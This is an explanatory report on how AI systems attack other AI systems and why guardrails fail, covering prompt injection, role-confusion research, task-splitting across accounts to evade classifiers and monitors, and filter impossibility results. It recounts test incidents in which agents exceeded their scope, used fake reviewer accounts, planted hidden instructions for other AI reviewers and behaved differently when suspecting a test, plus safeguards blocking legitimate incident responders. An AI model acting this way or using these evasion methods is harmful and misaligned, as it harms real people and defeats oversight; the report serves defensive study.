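# Guardrails against AI systems attacking other AI systems, and why they fail

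## How one AI system can attack another, and where a guardrail can stand

A guardrail is any measure, inside or outside an AI model, meant to stop an AI system from causing or suffering a particular harm. Examples include a model's training to refuse certain requests and a rule that blocks its access to payroll files. Early chatbots mostly answered people's questions, but companies now let AI systems read email, review code and spend money. Some of what these systems read comes from other AI systems, which may be faulty or controlled by someone with bad intentions.

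An AI system is built around a model, a trained network that takes in text and produces more text. The system also has instructions that describe its task, a memory of earlier work, tools such as a web browser or a command line, and permissions, meaning the accounts, files and keys that those tools can reach. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the system and sets its instructions and permissions. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, often over many steps without a person approving each one.

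A compromised system serves an outsider, who may want its data, a change in its behavior (such as a moderation system passing material it should block), or its permissions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, treats gaining permissions mostly as a step toward a further attack, in which someone who can only send text uses the agent's right to run programs to do the real damage.

### Three routes in

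The first route is conversation. A jailbreak is input that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse for safety reasons. The attacker, which can be a person or another model, talks to the target model directly, as any user would, and looks for a wording or a sequence of turns that works.

Prompt injection lets an attacker control a target without conversing with it. The attacker plants instructions in material the target will read as part of its work, and the target follows them as if its operator had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's AI to approve it. Approving a CV is harmless in itself, so safety training gives the model no reason to refuse, even though the order came from the wrong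 person. Criminals already use this method. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Zscaler found websites with hidden text that steers visiting agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

The third route is ordinary hacking of the software around the model, which involves no persuasion. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant required a click to start a built-in task but didn't check that a human had made it, so another browser extension could forge the click and make the assistant read the user's email. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, also began this way, with a malicious dataset that exploited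 the company's data-processing software.

Surveys divide attacks more finely than this. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) adds tampering with an agent's memory, tampering with the model itself, and planting false data that contains no instruction, such as a wrong figure in a financial record. A filter that looks for hidden commands will miss this false data.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell an order from a document

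A language model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. The operator's instructions, the user's request and the web page the agent has just opened are all part of that sequence and pass through the same layers of the network. Developers label each stretch of text as coming from the operator, the user or a tool, and they train models to give some labels more authority than others. But nothing in the network's design enforces this ranking. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) states that models lack a hard boundary between instructions and data.

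SQL injection is a similar problem in older software. An attacker types a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers stopped this with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before the visitor's text is added, so that the text can only be data. This works because SQL's grammar separates commands from data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that natural language has no such grammar. David C therefore prefers to think of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a system with privileges that a less privileged party can always, with enough effort, trick it into using.

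Researchers now understand fairly well how the confusion arises inside a model. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to detect which label was in force. Because the words were the same under every label, the probe could learn only the effect of the label. They next ran the probe on a conversation about gardening. Passages in the style of the model's private reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85% under the correct labels, 83% with all labels removed, and 85% with the whole conversation relabelled as user text. The result depended on the style of the text rather than its label, and an attacker can choose the style of the text they inject.

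The same researchers tested how this affects behaviour by asking agents to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to send away a secret file. The plain command worked in 0–2% of attempts on most models and 26% on the weakest. Adding fake reasoning written in the model's own style raised the rate to between 56% and 70%. Rewriting such fake reasoning to keep the argument but remove the style cut success from 61% to 10%. Across 1,000 attempts at ordinary prompt injection, success rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most. The attacked models were all OpenAI's, from 2025. Newer models may well resist this particular forgery, but a model that has learned to recognise a known trick can still misidentify the source of a text when the trick is new.

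*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in any model that represents instructions and data in the same space without enforced separation. The proof does not estimate how often attacks succeed, and it leaves open designs that enforce separation, either in a new kind of model or in the software outside it.

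### Where a guardrail can stand

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) sorts guardrails by whether they sit in a model, around a single agent, or at the point where one agent's action takes effect on another. When one system attacks another, it helps to also separate guardrails on the attacker's side from those on the target's side.

| Place | Typical guardrails | Who controls it |
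|---|---|---|
| In the attacking model | Training to refuse harmful requests | The model's developer; for an open-weight model, anyone who downloads and alters it |
| Around the attacking model | Classifiers on its inputs and outputs; limits on tools and network access | The company that serves the model, and the attacker's operator |
| In or around the target | Training to ignore planted instructions; filters on what it reads; limits on its permissions | The target's developer and operator |
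| Where the action takes effect | Rules that accept or reject an action before it happens | A shared platform, or all the parties jointly |

In this report, a classifier is a model that scores a text or an action and blocks it when the score passes a threshold. Many classifiers and all trained refusals are content-based restrictions, which are guardrails that allow or block something by judging the meaning of a text or the request it contains. A limit on network access, by contrast, applies regardless of the text's content.

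The target's owner does not control the protections in the first two rows of the table. Whoever runs the attacking system can weaken its guardrails, replace the model, or leave the protections off, and the target's owner will get no notice. Respectable organisations also weaken or remove safeguards. Axios reported that OpenAI had intentionally reduced its models' safeguards for the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for testing, got into real computer systems because somebody had misconfigured the test environment.

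The last row leaves open whom to trust to enforce the rule. Hyland-Wood and colleagues simulated a town of AI agents belonging to three organisations, one of which hosted the platform that refused crimes such as theft and intimidation. No crime got through while the host was honest, but 71 crimes by its own side did when it cheated. When each organisation checked every action for itself, the same cheating achieved nothing. Two of the three authors designed the checking protocol, and the agents had no means of attacking it, so the experiment is evidence about who should enforce the rule but does not test the protocol's security.

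### One code change, followed past every guardrail

Suppose Ana maintains a small project, a program that reads calendar files. She runs a reviewing agent that reads each proposed change, runs the project's tests and merges the change if it finds no problems. Ben runs a coding agent, which submits a bug fix that works but also brings in a component that steals passwords. The description includes a note to automated reviewers stating that the component has already passed a security check.

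Training can teach Ben's model to refuse harmful requests, but the model can only respond to what Ben asks. If he asks for a password stealer, it will probably refuse. If he asks for the bug fix in one session, a component that copies settings files in another and a note to reviewers in a third, no session contains the whole attack.

The company that serves the model can run a classifier over everything Ben sends and receives. The classifier might well catch the component, but it is unlikely to catch the note, because only Ana's side knows whether her project ever made such a check. Ben could also restrict where his agent may submit code, but he wants it to submit code to Ana. And if he runs an open-weight model on his own machine, there is no company to run the classifier.

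On Ana's side, a filter can inspect the note before her agent reads it, but honest contributors often write to reviewers too, and many mention checks they have run. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) argues that whether a text is an attack depends on its wording, the task the user has authorised, and the tools and trust rules of the system that reads it. The same sentence about a security check is useful to an agent that only summarises changes but dangerous to one that can merge them. Blocking known phrases also gives Ana little protection because, as David C warns, an attacker can rephrase endlessly.

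Ana is safer if she takes away her agent's permission to merge. The note can then cause nothing worse than a wrong recommendation, but the decision now depends on Ana, who may be tired and click "approve". Her agent also still runs the project's tests, which means running Ben's code. If the project's keys are on the same machine, that code can take them whatever the agent concludes about the note.

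Finally, the site that hosts the project can require approval from an account other than the submitter's before any merge. The rule checks only accounts and approvals, so the wording of the note can't change the result. But it doesn't verify what the code does or whether the second account also belongs to Ben.

Something close to this happened in July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models on hacking exercises with open internet access and the developers' classifiers switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* states that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It set up a second account that posed as an independent reviewer and vouched for the code, and planted hidden instructions for other AI coding assistants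 that might review it, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It also left a fake automated message telling the next AI that the change had approval, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report that Willison (2026) described. A human maintainer refused the change. AISI conceded that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably have stopped the agents.

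### Three kinds of attacker

Ben is a person using an AI. Guardrails on the attacking side are most likely to stop someone like him, because he has to convey his purpose to the model in some form, and the model may refuse or a classifier may flag the request. He can respond by splitting up the work or switching models.

The AISI agent was acting on its own in pursuit of a task, and nobody had asked it to deceive anyone. The request to solve a security exercise was legitimate, and the harmful steps came up partway through, so a check on the request alone would have found little to object to. AISI had not told the agent to leave real people alone because it assumed that a model with alignment training didn't need that instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, but agents overstepped in other runs where they had what they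 needed. It remains unclear how far the agent understood that its targets were real. AISI calls the behaviour new, while Willison found it "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet connection and the missing classifiers. Both can be right, because the conditions made an attack likely but the agent still chose the deception itself.

The remaining kind is an AI that somebody has hijacked. If Ana's reviewing agent believes the note, it starts acting for Ben, with Ana's permissions and without her knowledge. Researchers at Pillar Security demonstrated such a takeover on agents that Google used in the code repository of its agent-building kit. By manipulating the agents, an attacker could reach credentials and tamper with proposed changes, according to the OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026). Google removed the vulnerable workflows.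 Hyland-Wood and colleagues recommend treating a compromised agent as though it had a different owner, even when one organisation runs everything. This is sound advice but hard to follow, because a hijacked agent still uses its owner's credentials, and any system that checks only the caller's identity will let it in.

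## Refusals, classifiers and access rules on the attacking AI

A developer can try to stop its model from attacking another system by training it to refuse, running classifiers on what users send and receive, reviewing accounts for suspicious patterns, and restricting the most dangerous abilities to vetted customers. The operator can add its own instructions.

### What the developers forbid

The developers' written rules treat an attack on an AI system as ordinary hacking. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 forbids finding or exploiting vulnerabilities without the system owner's authorisation. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid breaking into another party's system, and Google's generative AI policy of December 2024 forbids malware, phishing and interference with other people's services. None of the three lists another company's AI as a separate kind of target. Anthropic's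 and Google's policies mention jailbreaks or bypassing safety filters, but mainly to protect the companies' own products.

Breaking into the server that runs an AI agent clearly falls under rules against unauthorised access. Talking a shop's chatbot into an undeserved refund is harder to classify, because the attacker only types into a chat box that the shop has opened to the public. This may not be unauthorised access, even if it is fraud.

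### Training the model to refuse

In refusal training, which happens before release, the developer gathers harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, then adjusts the model's parameters until it tends to refuse the harmful requests and help with the harmless ones. Agents need further training because a harmful step may come up hours into a harmless task. Developers therefore also give models simulated jobs and reward them for finishing without breaking the rules.

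Training produces a tendency that can hold in one setting and fail in another. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, showed this by replaying the AISI incident. They took the record of the Mythos 5 run at the point where the model was about to submit its malicious code, and condensed it into the kind of summary agents use to keep track of long jobs. They then added facts suggesting that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With each version, they let the model continue working with a simulated internet, and separately asked it whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would hurt anyone.

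After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but even with 16 edits it attacked in every run. AISI's researchers suggest the training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though confirming this would require details of how Anthropic trained the model.

When Mythos 5 did consider whether the maintainer was real, it often reached the convenient conclusion that the maintainer was not. It took the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI persona planted for the exercise, though many human programmers keep such files. In many other attacks, the model never raised the question of harm. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about it.

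Newer models do better on at least some tests. In replays of the AISI incident, newer Claude models began the attack in 0% to 13% of runs, compared with 83% for Mythos 5. Anthropic found a smaller improvement when it rebuilt a different incident, in which Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. In the rebuilt exercise, which had no solution within the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

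Järviniemi and colleagues got worse results when they had six other models take over a half-finished attack that Mythos 5 had prepared. Five of them frequently attacked even in conditions where, if asked, they said this would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. Starting from a prepared attack probably explains part of the difference from the earlier results. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that models were less likely to attack if they recognised the harm early, but almost never stopped once they had begun.

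According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training contributed to the improvement, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. AISI's researchers saw more suspicion of being tested in Opus 5.5's reasoning, and models that suspect a test of their alignment generally don't attack. But suspecting that the surroundings are simulated can have the opposite effect. In Anthropic's rebuilt exercise, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Attack rates in simulations may therefore understate or overstate a model's willingness to attack.

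An Anthropic experiment provides better evidence that training helps, because it changed the training itself rather than comparing models that differ in many other ways. Adding more alignment exercises reduced what the company calls biased reasoning, the habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. Anthropic measured this with a test it had kept out of the training, but the experiment measured only reasoning, not attacks.

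Newer models aren't always safer. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, with classifiers off, GPT-6 Astra attacked at a higher rate than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. None of these figures directly measures willingness to attack another AI. In the AISI incident, the model targeted an open-source project and used the AI coding assistants only to reach it.

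### Adding instructions

An operator can set further limits in plain language, for example by listing the systems the agent may access, but operators often don't. In the Anthropic exercises that led to real intrusions, the prompts stated that Claude had no internet access but not which systems were in scope.

Explicit instructions can reduce attacks. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary with 16 edits, Mythos 5 went from attacking in every run to attacking in 3 of 25. The instruction was in the agent's own notes, and it might carry more authority in the operator's prompt.

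An instruction is probably weakest when following it means failing the task. XenoSpectrum describes runs in which AISI's prompt mistakenly put the network the agent needed for the intended solution off limits. Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of 10 such runs.

### Classifiers outside the model

Since a model can misjudge its own actions, developers use other models to monitor it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that classifiers flag requests related to hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. The less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests instead of Fable, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes much the same system for the current model, with Opus 4.8 still answering most flagged hacking requests. Companies that build on Anthropic's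 programming interface have to configure the fallback themselves.

In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks with the classifiers switched on, although nobody was trying to evade the classifiers. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that bypasses a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. AISI made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks it probably can't prevent such jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale.

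In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, Forlini (2026) reports that the Trump administration used export controls in June to block distribution of Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, after reports of a jailbreak in Fable's safeguards against use for hacking. Anthropic later restored access.

Anthropic also checked whether its safeguards would have stopped the intrusions its models committed during testing. It concluded that Fable 5's hacking classifiers would have blocked all three main incidents. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the PyPI attack, the most worrying of the three. Mythos 5 had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated that as true. A monitor that relies on a model's explanation of its actions can be misled by the same bad reasoning as the model.

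Anthropic's hacking classifiers don't fully cover attacks on AI systems. Anthropic says they cover activities such as exploiting software flaws, scouting a network and moving through it, but it doesn't list writing deceptive text for another AI to read. Such text may contain nothing technical for the classifiers to detect.

### The same request from an attacker and a defender

Extending the classifiers to cover deceptive text would create a different problem, because defenders and attackers can ask for the same text. Suppose Ana, who maintains the calendar program, wants to know whether a false note would fool her reviewing agent. She asks a model to write fifty notes that mention security checks that never happened, and tries them on a copy of the agent. Ben asks for the same notes to attack her.

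The two requests may match word for word. Ana has a right to test the agent because she owns it, but her saying so doesn't prove it, since Ben can make the same claim. Refusing both requests would leave Ana's agent untested, but the model can't help her without also helping Ben with his attack. Anthropic acknowledges that much advanced work is "dual use" in this way, because the same queries are useful to security professionals but dangerous when they come from malicious users.

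Because attackers are rare, even an accurate classifier will mostly flag innocent people. If 100 out of a million requests are malicious, a classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 95 malicious requests and 9,999 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Innocent | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

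Only 95 of the 10,094 flagged requests, or about 0.9%, are attacks. Catching every attack would barely change this share, because flagged innocent requests would still outnumber attacks by about 100 to 1. For half of the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 innocent requests.

A second classifier that rechecks the flagged requests could help a great deal. If it had the same accuracy and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, about 90 attacks and 100 innocent requests would remain flagged. But their mistakes will be related if both classifiers use the same text. The first flags Ana's request because it resembles an attack, and the second will probably flag it for the same reason.

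The harm from a wrong flag depends on what the company does next. Anthropic's fallback gives the developer an answer from a slightly weaker model, which does much less harm than closing an account in the middle of a job might. Because mistakes do fairly little harm, it is easier to set the classifiers strictly. The company said at launch that it had tuned them to be cautious, that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure covers all three subjects and doesn't separate attackers from everyone else. If attackers are even roughly as rare as in the example, nearly all of those sessions came from innocent users.

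### Looking at the account, and at the person

A provider can learn more from a user's history than from a single request. Someone who saw Ben's three sessions together might notice that they belong to the same plan. Anthropic keeps traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. But it can see only its own traffic, so it would miss part of the plan if Ben took one of the three jobs to a different company.

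Review also means customers lose some privacy. Anthropic has announced a system for businesses that won't let it store their data, which runs the automated checks on records kept in the customer's own infrastructure.

If the review finds an attack, the provider can close the account. This works by cutting off access. There is little reason to expect the threat of closure to deter an AI agent, which has less to lose than a person who wants to keep a paid account. In one study using the simulated town of AI agents that Hyland-Wood and colleagues built, the median time between an agent's punishment and its next crime was one hour of game time. Most of those crimes came from a single agent whose prompt encouraged them, so the result may not apply widely.

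Access tiers let the provider decide in advance whom to trust. Fable 5.2 is available to paying customers. Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, is for vetted users. Security teams can apply for Mythos through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which also offers advanced hacking abilities on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. A separate programme serves life scientists. OpenAI has a similar trusted access scheme for cybersecurity.

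This solves much of the dual-use problem for Ana, because once the provider has checked who she is and what she works on, she no longer has to prove her intentions in every request. But the provider can't learn how the model will behave by checking who is using it. AISI could switch off the developers' classifiers because it was a trusted testing partner, and Mythos 5 targeted strangers while they were off. A vetted organisation with good intentions still needs other limits on what its agents can reach.

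### How guardrails blocked Hugging Face's defenders

In July 2026, a false alarm caused problems for a company under attack. After an AI agent broke into its systems, Hugging Face planned to have AI agents reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. Its log held more than 17,000 events, too many to read quickly by hand.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its team first tried to analyse the incident with leading commercial models, accessed over the internet. This meant sending the models large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because, in the company's words, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual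 days.

Critics of AI safeguards immediately cited the case. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, wrote that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security" and that American companies shouldn't restrict tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that during an attack, defenders can't have their tools refuse to examine malicious code or have a provider flag their account. His company's business depends on open models, and he had already opposed restrictions on them. Ng (2026), in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, concluded that open models increase safety by making cyber defence easier, but he accepted that models should refuse clearly criminal requests.

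Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised defenders to test a capable model on their own infrastructure before they need it.

The facts better support this narrower reading. The episode shows that safeguards can obstruct a defender, but it is little evidence of whether they stop attackers, because OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards on the model that broke in. Sacks is right that a restriction achieves little if an attacker can download an equally good model without it. How often that is possible depends on the gap between open and closed models. Forlini cites reports that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which would have put it below Fable 5, the model that Anthropic considered dangerous enough to need the new classifiers. Analysing a log is also less demanding than planning an intrusion, so a provider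 could in principle allow log analysis on a model that blocks intrusion planning, although this is difficult because both involve the same attack code.

Vetted access is the obvious remedy. If Hugging Face's security team had already been approved for a less restricted model, the provider could have lifted the blocks that stopped the team's work. But when Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June, it limited the version without hacking safeguards to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It had only announced plans to let other security organisations apply. The present programme is broader, but a team still has to apply before an emergency. Delangue also objects to vetted access in principle, because he values open models for letting his team work "without asking anyone's permission".

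Even with approval, Hugging Face would still have had its second reason for using GLM-5.2. The attack logs referred to stolen credentials, and analysing them on its own machines meant it didn't have to send that information to another company.

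## How attackers get around rules about content

Hugging Face's team got past a provider's block by switching to a model that had none, and attackers can do the same. Attackers can also get past a content-based restriction without switching models, by giving a false reason for the request, expressing it in a form the filter doesn't recognise, or splitting the task into parts that look harmless. These methods work because a filter checks a piece of text, while the harm depends partly on facts outside it, such as who owns the target and what the attacker will do with the answer.

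### A false but plausible purpose

A model can't distinguish Ana's request for false notes from Ben's because it can't check who owns the agent. An attacker can therefore claim to be a security tester, someone companies pay to break into their systems and report the weaknesses.

A developer could train the model to ignore stated reasons and judge only the requested act. Lying about the reason would then not help an attacker, but Ana could no longer get help testing her own reviewing agent. As long as a good reason makes the model more likely to help, attackers will offer one. Attackers can invent a plausible reason especially easily when the target is an AI system, because researchers routinely attack AI systems to find their weaknesses.

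### The same meaning in another form

A classifier learns from examples what harmful requests look like. An attacker can put a harmful request into another language, a cipher or a scene in a story. If the model behind the classifier can interpret that form and the classifier can't, the request gets through. This gap is probably widest where the classifier is much smaller than the model it protects, and providers have reason to keep classifiers small because the classifiers run on every message.

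Disguising a request can make the answer less useful, though. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso et al., 2025) tested about a dozen jailbreaks on models from DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most made the answers at least somewhat more harmful, but few jailbreaks leave a model's abilities intact. One automated method turned a question about deceiving a doctor to get drugs into a vague question about a character in a story. The automated grader gave the result a high score for harm, although the researchers thought it would lead to little harm. Wording that hides the purpose from a filter can also hide it from the model. The models tested are now old, however, and attackers can use other AI models to search for wordings that keep the meaning.

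### Splitting the task

Suppose a filter gives every text x a score s(x) between 0 and 1, and blocks the text when its score reaches a threshold t. An attacker divides a task W into parts w₁ to wₙ and sends each one as a separate request. The split beats the filter when

s(wᵢ) < t for every part, although s(W) ≥ t.

The attacker must also know how to put the answers back together. Here is a task with four parts, and a threshold of 0.7:

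| Text | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole task | 0.90 | Filter blocks it |
| Part A | 0.30 | Passes |
| Part B | 0.40 | Passes |
| Part C | 0.35 | Passes |
| Part D | 0.20 | Passes |

Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would stop part B, but it would also stop every honest request that scores as high. The attacker could then divide B again.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tested whether splitting a harmful task into parts gets it past guard models, which are language models that check other models' inputs and outputs. It used 253 harmful agent tasks, each split into six parts on average. Three guard models saw one part at a time and judged about 97% of the parts harmless. If their verdicts on different parts were independent, all six parts of a typical task would pass about 83% of the time (0.97⁶). When a part is refused, the attacker can reword it and try again. The researchers designed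 the tasks to be divisible, so the figures don't show how many real attacks would split this easily.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who split their task into parts and gave the model a false purpose for the work. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. It attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude Code is the only AI system the attackers are known to have deceived.

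The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were running defensive tests. Their software then divided each intrusion into technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a stolen password worked, and handed these to separate Claude agents. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The software kept track of the overall attack, so no agent needed to see it.

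People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from scouting to breaking in. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

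The campaign's persistence eventually led to its detection. At its peak, the software made thousands of requests, several per second, faster than any person could type. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, closing accounts as it found them and warning the organisations affected. It then improved its classifiers for detecting hacking and began work on systems to detect such campaigns earlier. Anthropic gives no start date, so it is hard to judge how much the attackers achieved before anyone noticed.

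### Scoring whole sessions

Since the pattern of requests exposed the campaign, a provider might score everything in a session or account together. One simple rule treats each score as an independent chance that the request belongs to an attack, and computes the chance that at least one does:

1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₙ)

For the four parts in the table, this gives 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.65 × 0.8, or about 0.78, which is over the threshold. But an honest security worker who makes ten requests that score only 0.15 each gets 0.80, so a threshold high enough to let the worker through would also let the attacker through. The monitor therefore has to assess whether the parts would make something harmful together, as well as adding up suspicion scores.

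Monitors can be good at recognising an attack split into parts when they see all the parts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), an ordinary monitor caught essentially every split task that stayed within one agent's session, with a modest rate of false alarms. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which mixing random harmless jobs in among the parts made the attack harder to recognise.

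It also cites an experiment in which an agent spread a hidden task over several proposed code changes, much as Ben might. Monitors given more of the history still missed the task, and only a monitor that tracked how suspicious signs built up caught it. Such a monitor still has to raise very few false alarms, because a provider can stop or review only a small share of innocent traffic.

### Sending the parts to different accounts and providers

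Session scoring fails if no session holds enough of the attack. If one account sends parts A and B and another sends C and D, the first account's combined score is 0.58 and the second's is 0.48, both below 0.7. The same happened with real monitors. The one that caught nearly every split task within a single session caught only 20% when the parts ran in different accounts.

The same researchers built a monitor that looks for connections across accounts. It caught distributed misuse 30% earlier in the attack than standard monitors did, with almost no added delay for about 99% of traffic. How much harm this prevents depends on which parts of the attack are finished by then. In a two-month exercise in which people tried to break the system, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same jailbreak in several accounts.

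A careful attacker might leave no such connection. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, tested this case with 91 tasks and 11,393 honest requests for the same capabilities the attacks needed. They allowed each defence to refuse at most 1% of those honest requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. All ten defences either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded those limits. On kinds of task that were new to the defences, at least 99% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt, and all succeeded within two attempts.

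One of the ten defences had an exact record of which operation each request served, and it failed too. A defender who knows what a request does still can't distinguish between two people who want the same thing done for different reasons. If honest users rarely want more than one of the parts of an attack, an account that asks for all of them stands out. But if the attacker requests each part from a new identity, each identity looks like an honest user who wanted one thing. The defender's best hope may then be to make new identities harder to get, for example by checking who is paying, which doesn't depend on the text of the requests.

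Even a provider that could link all its own accounts wouldn't see requests to its competitors. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) divided tasks by difficulty as well as by content. A strong, well-guarded model did the hard but harmless parts, and a weaker model without good safeguards did the easy but malicious parts. Together they produced hacking scripts, vulnerable code and manipulative posts at much higher rates than either model alone. The strong model never had to write anything harmful, so refusing every harmful request would not have stopped it from contributing. Companies could compare records to find such attacks, but their customers would lose more privacy.

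### Why no filter can judge meaning perfectly

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that better filters can't fully solve the problem. They describe a filter as a rule that passes any text in a permitted set and replaces any other text with something harmless, such as a refusal. They ask whether any such rule can work when whether a text is permitted depends on its meaning.

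Models write programs, and to tell malware from useful software, a filter has to decide what a program will do when it runs. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, shows that if some programs have a behaviour and others lack it, no method can correctly decide for every program whether it has that behaviour. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable.

No filter can always tell whether a program will ever delete a file. For any computation that touches no files, we can write a program that runs it to the end and then deletes a file. This program deletes a file only if the computation ends, so we could use a filter that was always right to find out whether the computation ends. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can work that out for every computation.

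Real computers have limited memory and real messages have limited length, so Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. Glukhov and colleagues therefore add a theorem about messages of limited length. They reason that if a text is forbidden, an encrypted copy should also be forbidden when the recipient has the key. For any permitted text, such as a pancake recipe, some code turns a forbidden text into exactly that text, and the recipient might have the key. A filter can't rule this out from the text alone, so to be consistent it has to forbid everything or permit everything.

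This proof assumes that the model can apply any code the user describes, that the user may hold a key unknown to the filter, and that the filter sees only the model's output. The first assumption was doubtful in 2023, when models often made mistakes applying codes, but an agent that can run programs now has little trouble with a cipher. The other two are harder to satisfy. Someone who designs a code to turn a particular forbidden text into a recipe must already have that text. An ordinary cipher avoids this problem, but its output looks scrambled, and a provider could block scrambled text, though this would inconvenience some honest users.

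A filter could also read the user's request and find the cipher instructions there. The authors concede that their theorem doesn't cover filters that examine both sides of the conversation, but they reply that working out what arbitrary instructions will do raises the undecidable problem again.

Glukhov and colleagues' remaining argument is that an attacker can get past even a filter that judges every single text correctly, by splitting a forbidden text into permitted pieces. They write the forbidden text as w = S(e₁, …, eₙ), where the pieces e₁ to eₙ are all permitted and S is the structure that joins them. The filter checks only the pieces, and the attacker uses S to put them together. In the extreme case, two permitted answers are enough, because they can stand for 0 and 1 and so spell out any text over many separate conversations. Glukhov and colleagues point out that Isaac Asimov used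 a similar loophole in his robot stories, where several robots each take an innocent step towards poisoning someone.

This attack has limits too. A model that supplies only single letters doesn't help the attacker, because anyone who knows how to arrange them already knows the text. Splitting is useful when the pieces are hard to make and the structure is easy to learn, as with a complicated program whose overall design is public.

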